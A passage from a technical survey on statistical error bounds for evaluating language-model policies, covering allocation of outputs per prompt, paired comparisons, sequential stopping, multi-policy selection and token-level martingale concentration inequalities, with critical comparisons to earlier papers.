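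A new prompt often does cost extra. The model has to process the prompt before it writes the first output, and later outputs can reuse that computation. Someone may also have to write the prompt. Let c_p be the cost of starting a prompt and c_o the cost of each output, so that the evaluation costs n(c_p + Kc_o). Solving for n and substituting into the two-stage bound shows that the squared margin is proportional to (c_p + Kc_o)(1 + 1/√K)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Tang and colleagues' first rule:

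K = (c_p/c_o)^(2/3), or 1 if that is larger.

Their second rule starts from the variance instead. Multiplying out (c_p + Kc_o)(τ_b² + τ_w²/K) leaves two terms that depend on K: Kc_oτ_b², which rises, and c_pτ_w²/K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

K = √((c_p/c_o) · (τ_w²/τ_b²)), or 1 if that is larger.

Suppose experts write the prompts, each prompt costs as much as eight outputs, and the budget equals the cost of 9,000 outputs. The table gives the standard error of Ĵ for two policies with the same total variance of 0.06.

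| K | n | Outputs | Standard error, τ_b² = 0.02, τ_w² = 0.04 | Standard error, τ_b² = 0.04, τ_w² = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,800 | 0.0067 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 750 | 3,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0077 |
| 8 | 562 | 4,496 | 0.0067 | 0.0087 |
| 16 | 375 | 6,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0105 |

For the first policy, both rules give K = 4, which lowers the standard error by 18% compared with K = 1. For the second, the variance rule gives K = 2, which lowers it by only 4%, and the 2/3-power rule still gives K = 4, which loses that gain. The 2/3-power rule depends only on costs because the bound behind it treats both parts of the error as equally variable. The variance rule is the better choice for an evaluator who can estimate the variances, though any K near the optimum does almost as well.

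The case for repeating prompts is weak when a new prompt requires only extra computation. In *How Low Can You Go*, a prompt takes up at most 512 of the 1,536 tokens in a sequence. Even if reading a token took as much computation as writing one, c_p/c_o would be 0.5, and the variance rule would give K above 1 only if τ_w² were more than twice τ_b².

Estimating the two variances requires a pilot sample with at least two outputs per prompt. The average within-prompt sample variance estimates τ_w². The variance of the prompt averages overstates τ_b² by τ_w²/K, so the evaluator has to subtract that amount. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used five answers per question to estimate the between-question variance of the difference between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the subtraction, the relative error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled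 questions.

### A population of prompts or a fixed benchmark

The floor of τ_b²/n exists because J is an average over a population of prompts. If the evaluator cares only about the n prompts in the benchmark, the target is Ĵ_∞ and the first part of the error disappears. The variance is then τ_w²/(nK), with τ_w² averaged over those prompts, and more outputs per prompt can make it arbitrarily small. With 1,000 prompts and K = 10, Hoeffding's margin is 0.014 for the fixed benchmark and 0.043 for the population. The best allocation also changes to Neyman's classical rule for sampling from groups, which gives each prompt a number of outputs proportional to the standard deviation of its scores.

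Pooling all nK scores as if they were independent gives the wrong interval for both targets. Ye cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues from repeated runs of coding problems, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. The formulas give exactly these factors if three-quarters of the variance lies between problems and each problem gets five runs.

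An evaluator may also score a random subset of a fixed benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for this case, which in the present notation, for n prompts out of N₀, is

(1 − n/N₀) τ_b²/n + τ_w²/(nK).

The first term is close to the population value when n is a small fraction of the benchmark, and it is zero when n = N₀.

Even on a fixed benchmark, one output per prompt doesn't show how much repeated outputs would vary. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and estimate the average over all 4,400 runs. If the five runs always agree, a single run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator has no evidence that they agree. They prove that any valid interval based on one run per task must therefore have a width of order 1/√M for M tasks, even when the runs agree.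 If the evaluator repeats a fixed fraction of the tasks and the runs agree, the width can shrink as 1/M. In replays of recorded results from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, they sampled one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn uniformly, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

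### Measured noise, and two policies on the same prompts

Evaluators often want to know which of two policies is better, and here repeated outputs can be worth much more. Suppose both policies answer the same n prompts, K times each, and write g₁ and g₂ for their expected rewards. The estimated difference has variance

Var(g₁(x) − g₂(x))/n + (τ_w₁² + τ_w₂²)/(nK),

where τ_w₁² and τ_w₂² are the two within-prompt variances. If the policies find the same prompts hard, the first term nearly vanishes. The second does not, because each policy samples its outputs independently.

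Wang measured both terms on more than 100,000 pairs of models, calling the first data noise and the second prediction noise. For pairs of similar accuracy p, the total variance of the difference on a single question was usually close to p(1 − p), half of what two separate sets of questions would give. This would result if both policies had the same probability of success on each question and these probabilities followed a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Half the variance of each score would then lie between questions and half within them. Pairing cancels the between-question half and leaves the within-question half from each policy, for a total of p(1 − p).

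The next table gives Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models near 50% accuracy.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate questions, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
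| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work best together because they remove different parts of the noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were evaluated on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, the exchange rate above makes 36 answers to each question worth 18.5 new questions, compared with fewer than two for a single policy with ρ = 1/2.

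The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the sampling settings. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, prediction noise made up most of the total noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise made up most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the noise may divide differently for learned rewards on a continuous scale.

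The division of variance among its sources differs widely between benchmarks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences among questions made up about 80% of the variance of the mean score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that spent the same budget first on more questions and then on alternative prompt wordings. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model was the largest component of variance, at 43.8%. Sampling more prompts or outputs does not reduce this component, because a different judge defines a different J.

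Hoeffding's bound gives a wider margin when two policies are compared on shared prompts than on separate ones. The paired differences lie between −1 and 1, so their range is 2, and the margin for 1,000 shared prompts is 0.086. If each policy has its own set of 1,000 prompts, the margin is 0.061. The paired margin is wider because the bound uses only the range, so it must cover the case where the policies succeed on exactly opposite prompts. Variance-based bounds give a narrower margin when the paired differences vary little. If the 1,000 differences have a sample standard deviation of 0.1, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.030.

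### Stopping early

Evaluators often watch the average as scores arrive and stop when the interval looks good enough. The guarantees so far bound the failure probability by δ only at one sample size chosen in advance. If an evaluator checks a roughly normal average at ten equally spaced sample sizes, at least one of the 95% intervals misses J about 19% of the time, and this probability tends to 1 as the checks continue. An evaluator who stops as soon as the interval clears a threshold tends to stop on one of those misses.

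Stopping once the interval reaches a target width is harmless with Hoeffding's interval, because its width depends only on n. With a variance-based interval, a chance run of similar scores can narrow the interval too soon and trigger the stop.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends one for evaluators who monitor uncertainty after each query. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain J. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

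One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide δ among the checks. With ten scheduled checks at δ/10 each, Hoeffding's margin at n = 1,000 rises from 0.043 to 0.055. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) allows a check after every observation by giving the nth check a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. The margin at n = 1,000 is then 0.095. More refined constructions need fewer samples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Cer-Eval* that for small ε and δ, reaching a margin of ε with unrestricted stopping takes a number of samples proportional to (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε², and that no method can improve on this rate. Unrestricted stopping adds the term ln ln(1/ε), which grows very slowly, from 1.1 at ε = 0.05 to 1.5 at ε = 0.01.

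The betting intervals of the previous section give a confidence sequence with almost no change. In the game for the true mean, the evaluator's expected money never exceeds 1, even if the evaluator quits as soon as the money reaches 1/δ. The probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, which is Ville's inequality. So the evaluator can discard a candidate value as soon as the money in its game reaches 1/δ, without waiting for the last score. The money is an e-process, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 under every stopping rule.

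*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate a model on a fixed pool of N items when checking each answer is expensive. A cheaper model first predicts the loss on every item. In each round, the method selects an item at random, with higher probability if its prediction appears more likely to be wrong, and obtains its true loss. It then averages the losses over the pool, using predicted losses for the unchecked items, and adds a correction for the new item equal to the true loss minus the predicted loss, all divided by N times the item's selection probability. Dividing by that probability makes the result an unbiased estimate of the pool average, so it can serve as the next bet in the game. A final Hoeffding term bounds the gap between the pool average and the population average.

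The experiments in *CELEUS* stopped when a 95% interval reached a total width of 0.05. Across three benchmarks, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than ordinary betting with uniform sampling. On MMLU, the number fell from 8,144 to 3,242. A version with neither predictions nor selective sampling still needed 37% to 46% fewer, so much of the gain comes from exploiting the finite pool. The method generates the evaluated model's answers for the whole pool in advance, so it reduces only the checking. It also needs a large pool. With N = 1,000 and the settings used in the experiments, the Hoeffding term alone adds 0.047 on each side, so the interval could never reach the target width.

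Cer-Eval repeatedly divides the test items into groups with similar losses, using a nearest-neighbour classifier on text embeddings, and draws the next item from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o and three smaller models. At an error level of 1.5 times ε*, where ε* is the level that a full evaluation achieves, Cer-Eval saved 30% to 40% of the items on MMLU and on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but only 10% on AlpacaEval. At ε* itself, it saved 5% to 10% on MMLU and MATH. Fixing the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's two-sided bound would save about 45% at 1.5 times ε*, more than Cer-Eval saved on any of the three benchmarks. Sequential methods are more useful when the evaluator doesn't know the required precision beforehand, as when testing whether a score exceeds a threshold.

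Cer-Eval's guarantee also has a gap, because the proof assumes a fixed partition while the algorithm learns the partition from the same losses it uses for the intervals. In a synthetic test in *CELEUS*, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. Wang and colleagues saw no misses in their own simulations, but they ran only 20 repetitions per scenario, so their result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

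### Choosing the best of several policies

If a developer evaluates L candidate policies and reports the highest average score, that average is biased upwards because the winner's sample is likely to have been favourable. Suppose 20 policies all have J = 0.70 and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. Each average over 1,000 prompts then has a standard error of 0.0095. If each policy is evaluated on a separate sample, the highest average will exceed 0.70 by about 0.018 in expectation.

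The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each policy's interval has a failure probability of δ/L, all L intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and so the winner's does too, however the developer picked it. Hoeffding's margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2L/δ) / 2n).

For L = 20 in the running example, this margin is 0.058, about 35% wider than for a single policy. It grows slowly with L, and even 1,000 candidates widen it by only about 70%. The argument doesn't require independence between policies, so all of them can answer the same prompts. The policy with the highest average also has a true J within 2ε of the best candidate's, which limits the harm from a wrong choice.

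Confidence sequences can be combined with the union bound in the same way. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses them to stop as soon as the interval for the best of several system configurations no longer overlaps any of the others.

The list of candidates has to be complete before the evaluation begins. A developer who looks at the scores, adjusts a policy and tests it again on the same prompts has added a candidate that depends on the sample, and needs fresh prompts for a simple guarantee. (Training a policy against the reward model that scores it is a separate problem, which fresh prompts do not solve.)

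PAC-Bayes bounds extend the union bound to unequal weights, mixtures of policies and infinite sets of candidates. Before the evaluation, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over policies, called the prior. After it, the developer may choose any distribution Q, called the posterior, and deploy a policy drawn from Q. The price of the choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q/P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. With the training penalty again set to zero, Tang and colleagues bound the sampling error of the average reward under Q by

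√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / 2n) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / 2nK),

simultaneously for every Q. With a uniform prior over L policies, picking a single one costs ln L, just as in the union bound. Spreading Q evenly over the best five of 20 costs only ln 4.

The proof of this version has a flaw. It establishes a high-probability event for one value of a constant λ, then chooses the best λ separately for each Q. The flaw doesn't matter when Q selects a single policy and the prior is uniform, because the divergence is then ln L for every policy and the same λ is best for all of them. For general Q, a version that Maurer proved in 2004 is valid. Applied to the prompt averages, it gives a margin of √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)). For the best of 20 policies, the margin is 0.071, so the plain union bound is better for that task.

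Unequal weights help when the developer favours one policy in advance. To select a single policy, the developer can apply the union bound with δ divided among the candidates in proportion to their prior probabilities. If the favourite gets half of δ and the other 19 candidates split the rest equally, the favourite's margin is 0.047 and the others' are 0.061. With equal shares, all 20 margins are 0.058.

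In principle, the prior could also cover every setting of a network's weights, and Tang and colleagues derive a formula for the divergence under an idealised model of training. But with 1,000 prompts, Maurer's version gives a margin of 0.1 only if the divergence is at most about 13. A distribution over billions of weights would have to stay extremely close to its prior to meet that limit, so a short list of candidates fixed in advance is the practical choice for most evaluations.

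## Bounding the spread of one output's reward, token by token

Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of an output's reward. But a policy makes T random choices in sequence to produce each output, and if each choice can change the reward only a little, the reward may vary much less than its range allows.

For a fixed prompt x, let r(y) be the reward of an output y, and let g be the policy's expected reward on that prompt. This section bounds how far r(y) can be from g for one sampled output, which limits the within-prompt part of the sampling error.

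### McDiarmid's inequality

The sensitivity vector c has one entry per token position. The entry cⱼ is the most that the reward can change when only the token in position j changes. This maximum covers every possible output, including gibberish that the policy would almost never produce. If two outputs differ in several positions, their rewards differ by at most the sum of cⱼ over those positions, because we can turn one output into the other one token at a time.

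Suppose for a moment that the policy draws its T tokens independently. McDiarmid proved in 1989 that, for any t > 0,

P(|r(y) − g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/‖c‖²), where ‖c‖² = c₁² + c₂² + … + c_T².

The number ‖c‖² is a variance proxy that plays the role of B² in Hoeffding's bound. If the reward is the average of 500 token scores, each of which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on its own token, then every cⱼ is 1/500 and ‖c‖² is also 1/500. The reward of a single output then lies within 0.061 of g with probability at least 0.95. Hoeffding's bound for a single output gives a margin of 1.36, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

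A language model's tokens depend on one another, and McDiarmid's inequality can fail completely without independence. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, remark that such failures are trivial to construct. Suppose a policy writes "yes" or "no" with equal probability as its first token and then repeats that token 499 times, and the reward is the share of tokens that are "yes". Replacing any one token changes the reward by 1/500, so McDiarmid's formula would put the probability of a reward 0.5 or more from the mean below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. But the reward is always 0 or 1, and both are 0.5 from the mean.

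The formula fails because c describes an edit to a finished text. When the policy draws a different token, it also writes a different continuation, so the later tokens can change the reward too.

### One term per token

The proof for dependent tokens follows the expected reward as the policy writes. Let Mₖ be the expected final reward given the first k tokens. Before the policy has written anything, M₀ = g, and once the output is complete, M_T = r(y). For a mathematics answer, Mₖ might hover around 0.7 for a hundred tokens and then drop to 0.2 when the policy writes a wrong number. Let Δₖ = Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁ be the change when token k appears. The changes add up to the total deviation:

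r(y) − g = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

The next change has mean zero whatever the first k − 1 tokens were, because Mₖ₋₁ already averages over all the ways the policy could continue. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and its changes are martingale differences.

The differences are generally not independent, so the expectation of a product no longer splits into a product of expectations, as it did in Hoeffding's proof. The martingale property makes up for this. Suppose that, for any first k − 1 tokens, Δₖ lies in an interval of length at most dₖ. Fix all the tokens except the last. Then only Δ_T is still random, it has mean zero, and Hoeffding's lemma applies to it:

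E[exp(λ(Δ₁ + … + Δ_T))] ≤ exp(λ²d_T²/8) · E[exp(λ(Δ₁ + … + Δ_T₋₁))].

Repeating the step for token T − 1, then T − 2, and so on, removes one difference at a time and leaves exp(λ²(d₁² + … + d_T²)/8). Markov's inequality and the best choice of λ then give

P(|r(y) − g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/(d₁² + … + d_T²)).

*Concentration of Measure without Independence* (Kontorovich and Raginsky, 2016) uses this form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The interval containing Δₖ may depend on the earlier tokens, as long as its length is at most dₖ. Some authors instead assume that |Δₖ| is at most dₖ. That allows an interval of length 2dₖ, so the exponent in their bound is a quarter as large.

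To find dₖ, we fix the first k − 1 tokens and compare two choices, a and b, for token k. The length of the interval is the largest possible gap between the expected final rewards after a and after b. If the tokens are independent, the continuation has the same distribution in both cases, so we can put the same continuation after a and after b, and the two rewards differ by at most cₖ. We can therefore take dₖ = cₖ, which proves McDiarmid's inequality. A language model's continuations after a and after b have different distributions, so bounding the gap requires a different argument.

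### Two coupled continuations

A coupling generates two random objects together so that each still has its own correct distribution. For a single token, the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve is the total variation distance between the two distributions. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) gives this as an equivalent definition of the distance.

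In the earlier example, "yes", "no" and "maybe" have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after one opening and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the other. We can draw the two next tokens jointly so that both are "yes" with probability 0.4, both are "no" with probability 0.3, and both are "maybe" with probability 0.1. The tokens then match with probability 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the first text gets "yes" and the second gets "maybe". Each token still has its original distribution, and the tokens differ with probability 0.2, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

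Now build two whole outputs, Y and Z, in this way. They share their first k − 1 tokens, and then Y has token a in position k while Z has token b. At each later position, the policy supplies one next-token distribution for Y's history and another for Z's, and we draw the two tokens with the coupling that makes them agree as often as possible. Each output, taken alone, continues exactly as the policy would have continued it. The gap between the two expected rewards is therefore the expected value of r(Y) − r(Z). Writing vⱼ for the probability that Y and Z differ in position j, we get

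dₖ ≤ cₖ + cₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ + … + c_T v_T.

Token k contributes its full sensitivity because Y and Z are certain to differ there. Each later token contributes its sensitivity multiplied by the probability that Y and Z differ at that token.

A language model keeps token k in its context, so the two histories never become identical, and the texts can diverge again at any later position. In a process with a short memory, the texts would match at every later position once they had matched for a few tokens in a row.

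### The influence matrix

The influence matrix H limits how the change spreads. For positions i < j, Li defines its entry as

H(i, j) = max TV(π(· | x, u, a, w), π(· | x, u, b, w)).

The maximum runs over all pairs of tokens a and b in position i, all texts u that fill the positions before i, and all texts w that fill the positions between i and j. When i ≥ j the entry is zero, because a token cannot influence the distribution of an earlier token or of itself. Since w is the same on both sides, H measures only direct influence. If each token depends only on the one before it, as in a Markov chain, only the entries of H for neighbouring positions can be nonzero.

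The network's internal activations at the positions of w can change even when the tokens of w are held fixed. Li writes that H is zero outside the window in sliding-window attention, where each position can look back only a fixed number of tokens. This is true of a network with one attention layer. With several layers, the activations can carry information about token i one window further per layer, even if the tokens in between stay the same.

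By position j, the histories of Y and Z may differ in many places. To compare the two next-token distributions, change Y's history into Z's one token at a time, starting from position k. Positions where the two agree need no change, and each replacement at a position m where they differ moves the distribution by at most H(m, j). By the triangle inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most the sum of these entries. Averaging over everything the two texts might contain gives

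vⱼ ≤ H(k, j) + H(k+1, j) vₖ₊₁ + … + H(j−1, j) vⱼ₋₁.

Working through this from left to right shows what it adds up. For the first token after the change, vₖ₊₁ ≤ H(k, k+1). For the one after that,

vₖ₊₂ ≤ H(k, k+2) + H(k, k+1) · H(k+1, k+2).

The change reaches position k + 2 either directly or by way of position k + 1. In general there is one term for every route from k to j, and each term is the product of the direct influences along its route. The routes with s steps are the entries of the matrix power Hˢ, so the total is an entry of

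Γ = I + H + H² + … + Hᵀ⁻¹ = (I − H)⁻¹.

The sum ends there because no route through T positions has more than T − 1 steps. So vⱼ ≤ Γ(k, j), and therefore

dₖ ≤ Γ(k, k) cₖ + Γ(k, k+1) cₖ₊₁ + … + Γ(k, T) c_T.

The right-hand side is the kth entry of the vector Γc. It limits how much the policy's draw of token k can change the expected reward, both directly and through everything that follows. Substituting it into the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives Li's main theorem:

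P(|r(y) − g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/‖Γc‖²).

With independent tokens, H is zero, Γ is the identity matrix and the bound becomes McDiarmid's.

The theorem sets no limit on the entries of H, but its bound can be very loose when they are not small. Suppose every earlier token has a direct influence of only 0.02 on every later one. Over 500 tokens, the bound on the probability that a change in the first token reaches the last is 0.02 × 1.02⁴⁹⁸, or about 384. The proof would still work if we replaced every entry of Γ above 1 by 1, since the entries are upper bounds on probabilities, but Li's theorem does not include this step.

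The maximum in H can also depend on behaviour that never occurs. For example, the earlier policy that writes "yes" or "no" and repeats it 499 times could follow either of two rules. If it copies the first token, the first token has influence 1 on every later token, all other influences are zero, and ‖Γc‖² is 1.002. If it copies the previous token, each token has influence 1 on its successor, Γ has a 1 in every position on and above the diagonal, and ‖Γc‖² is 167. Both versions of the policy write the same outputs with the same probabilities. They differ only in how they would continue a text that mixes "yes" and "no", which neither ever writes. The proof can't simply leave such texts out, because the intermediate histories between Y and Z join the beginning of one text to the end of the other, and the policy might never write the result. Li suggests, as future work, replacing the maximum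 over histories with an average over those the policy produces.

### From one output to many

Suppose the evaluator samples K independent outputs for the same prompt. The proof above showed that the moment generating function of r(y) − g is at most exp(λ²‖Γc‖²/8). For the sum of K independent copies, we multiply K such bounds and get exp(Kλ²‖Γc‖²/8). The rest of Hoeffding's proof then gives, for the average r̄ of the K rewards,

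P(|r̄ − g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kt²/‖Γc‖²).

The margin at failure probability δ is √(‖Γc‖² ln(2/δ)/(2K)).

c and H may vary with the prompt. With n prompts and K outputs for each, let V be the average of ‖Γc‖² over the prompts. Multiplying the nK moment generating functions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Ĵ is within √(V ln(2/δ)/(2nK)) of Ĵ_∞, the average expected reward on the sampled prompts. The rest of the sampling error comes from the choice of prompts, and an analysis of tokens cannot reduce it.

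### Three tokens worked through

Consider a policy that writes three tokens, each either "good" or "bad". The first is equally likely to be either, and each later token repeats the one before it with probability 0.75. The next-token probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 after "good" and 0.25 and 0.75 after "bad", so the direct influence between neighbours is 0.5. The first token has no direct influence on the third, because the second is held fixed. The rows of H are therefore (0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0), and the rows of Γ are

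(1, 0.5, 0.25), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1).

The entry 0.25 is the first token's indirect influence on the third, 0.5 × 0.5. This value is exact here because the third token is "good" with probability 0.625 if the first was "good" and 0.375 if the first was "bad", a difference of 0.25.

Take a reward of 1 if the last token is "good" and 0 otherwise. Its sensitivity vector is (0, 0, 1), so Γc is (0.25, 0.5, 1) and

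‖Γc‖² = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.3125.

If the reward is instead the average of three token scores, each 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", every sensitivity is 1/3, so Γc is (0.583, 0.5, 0.333) and ‖Γc‖² is about 0.70. If the tokens were independent, the two variance proxies would be 1 and 0.33.

Both rewards have range 1, so Hoeffding's variance proxy is 1 for each. With K = 100 outputs and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.136 for both. The token-level margin is smaller for the average of three scores (0.114) but larger for the last-token reward (0.156).

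For the last-token reward, all of the loss comes from Hoeffding's lemma and none from the coupling. The first token moves the expected reward between 0.375 and 0.625, the second between 0.25 and 0.75, and the third between 0 and 1. The coupling adds no loss because the lengths of these intervals, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, are exactly the entries of Γc. Hoeffding's lemma allows for each difference being at either end of its interval with equal probability. In this policy the second and third tokens split 75 to 25, so their differences have only three-quarters of the variance that the lemma allows. The smallest variance proxies that would work are 1 for the last-token reward and 0.61 for the average. Li lists a Bernstein-type version, which would use the actual variances, as another direction for future work.

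### Earlier forms of the bound

Li criticizes earlier results on two grounds. Many of them reduce the dependence between tokens to one number before combining it with the sensitivities, which loses information. Li calls this scalar collapse. Others avoid this loss but, according to Li, require conditioning on the whole sequence at once, which doesn't suit text written from left to right. The earlier papers only partly support these criticisms.

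The main theorem of Kontorovich and Ramanan can fairly be described as scalar collapse. It uses a matrix of total influences, whose entry for positions i and j compares the distributions of everything from position j onwards after two different tokens in position i. The variance proxy is 4T times the square of the largest sensitivity times the square of the matrix's largest row sum, so a reward that depends on one token is treated as if it depended equally on all T. But *A Linear Programming Inequality with Applications to Concentration of Measure*, a short note by Kontorovich from 2006, had already given each position its own weight. It multiplies the sensitivity vector by the same matrix and bounds the sum of the squared martingale differences by the squared length of the result. This is Li's matrix–vector form with a different matrix. The note uses the version of Azuma's inequality with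 |Δₖ|, so its exponent is a quarter as large as Li's, and its final tail bound separates the matrix from the vector again.

For a Markov chain with influence θ between neighbours, Kontorovich and Ramanan show that the largest row sum of their matrix is at most 1/(1 − θ), which is finite for every θ below 1. Li also writes that their approach breaks down when θ is 0.5 or more, but this seems to be a misreading. Li sums the powers of their matrix, as if it held direct influences like H. Their matrix already contains the indirect influences, and they never sum its powers.

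The matrix–vector form with Li's constant appears in the proof in *Concentration inequalities for random fields via coupling*, by Chazottes, Collet and colleagues. The proof uses the same martingale and also couples two continuations. Its second-to-last line bounds the moment generating function by exp(λ²‖Dc‖²/8), where D holds the largest probabilities that the coupled continuations differ at each later position. Choosing λ at that point would have given the bound 2 exp(−2t²/‖Dc‖²). The proof then replaces ‖Dc‖ with the product of two norms, so the theorem states only a weaker bound. Li places this paper among the methods that need global conditioning, but its martingale and couplings condition only on earlier symbols. The confusion may come from the paper's applications to models of magnets on a lattice, which have no natural order of past and future.

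Paulin does state the matrix–vector form as a theorem, again with the constant 2. Li cites Paulin only for spectral methods, which take up the other half of that paper. Paulin's theorem allows any rule for coupling two continuations that share their first k − 1 tokens and differ in the next, a construction due to Marton. The theorem also allows tokens to be grouped into blocks. With one token per block, its variance proxy is ‖Γc‖², where Γ contains the probabilities that the coupled continuations disagree. Li's proof uses one such coupling, built step by step, so Li's theorem follows from Paulin's once (I − H)⁻¹ is shown to bound those probabilities. Kontorovich and Raginsky prove an even more general version and note that the constant cannot exceed 2, because McDiarmid's inequality is a special case of the bound.

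The choice of coupling matters for long texts. The bound depends on the probability that the two continuations differ at each position, whereas Chazottes and colleagues minimise the probability that they differ anywhere. Two 499-token continuations will almost always differ somewhere, yet they may agree at most positions. Paulin notes that minimising the probability of any difference is not always best. Li couples the tokens one at a time, which lets the two texts agree again after a difference.

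Earlier papers also used direct influences. Djellout, Guillin and Wu (2004), in *Transportation cost-information inequalities and applications to random dynamical systems and diffusions*, assume that changing the symbol s steps back moves the next symbol's distribution by at most aₛ. If the aₛ sum to S < 1, their result gives a variance proxy of T times the largest squared sensitivity, divided by (1 − S)². Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi (2020), in *Optimal Gaussian concentration bounds for stochastic chains of unbounded memory*, improve this to ‖c‖²/(1 − S)² by keeping the individual sensitivities. Like Li, they measure the influence of one earlier symbol with all the other earlier symbols fixed, and they let the next symbol depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. Li derives the same bound as a corollary but doesn't cite their paper.

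One of their examples resembles a very small language model. Each symbol is +1 or −1, and the next one is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵘ), where u is a weighted sum of all earlier symbols plus a constant. Flipping the symbol s steps back changes u by twice the absolute value of its weight, and the probability changes by at most half as much as u. The influence aₛ is therefore at most the absolute value of that weight, and the bound applies whenever the weights' absolute values add up to less than 1.

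Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi also show that the limit S = 1 cannot be raised. For any ε > 0, there is a two-symbol process whose influences sum to at most 1 + ε and for which no single C gives a bound of the form C‖c‖² at every length. This is consistent with Li's theorem, which has no condition on the sum, because the entries of Γ can grow with T in such cases.

The next table applies each form of the bound to the three-token example. Every row uses the same total influences, so the bounds differ only in their constants and in how they combine the influences with the sensitivities.

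| Source of the bound | How it combines influence and sensitivity | Variance proxy, last token only | Variance proxy, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontorovich and Ramanan | 4T × (largest row sum)² × (largest cⱼ)² | 36.75 | 4.08 |
| Djellout and colleagues | T × (largest cⱼ)² / (1 − S)² | 12 | 1.33 |
| Kontorovich, before separating the norms | 4‖Γc‖² | 5.25 | 2.81 |
| Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi | ‖c‖² / (1 − S)² | 4 | 1.33 |
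| Chazottes and colleagues, as stated | ‖Γ‖² ‖c‖² | 2.15 | 0.72 |
| Paulin; Li | ‖Γc‖² | 1.31 | 0.70 |

In the fifth row, ‖Γ‖ is the largest factor by which Γ can stretch any vector. Separating the matrix from the vector barely loosens the bound for the average of three scores. The form of the bound matters far more for the last-token reward, where most of the sensitivities are zero.

Li adds an explicit Γ, built position by position from next-token distributions. Paulin's theorem requires the probability that two coupled continuations differ at each later position, but leaves the user to find a coupling and compute these probabilities. Kontorovich and Raginsky sum the powers of a matrix of direct influences, but they measure the influence on a token with all the other tokens fixed, including the later ones. Li's objection to global conditioning is justified here, because a language model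 does not directly supply the distribution of a token given the text that follows it. Their sum also converges only under a condition on the matrix, whereas Li's always ends after T terms.

An evaluator can run the model on two histories that differ in one token and calculate the total variation distance between the resulting next-token distributions. But H requires the maximum of this distance over all such pairs, and tests on some pairs cannot rule out a larger value on an untested pair.

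## When token sensitivity tightens the guarantee, and when it does not

For K outputs to one prompt, the token bound and Hoeffding's bound give margins of the same form, √(V ln(2/δ)/(2K)). The variance proxy V is ‖Γc‖² in the token bound and B² in Hoeffding's. The number of outputs needed for a given margin is proportional to V, so the bound with the smaller V needs fewer outputs. Li compares ‖Γc‖² with the proxies in earlier bounds for dependent sequences but not with B². The comparisons below rely on Li's theorem but are not Li's own.

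An evaluator who knows c and H can compute both proxies before drawing any outputs and use the smaller one. This requires no adjustment to δ, unlike choosing between intervals after seeing the scores.

### What the token bound needs in order to win

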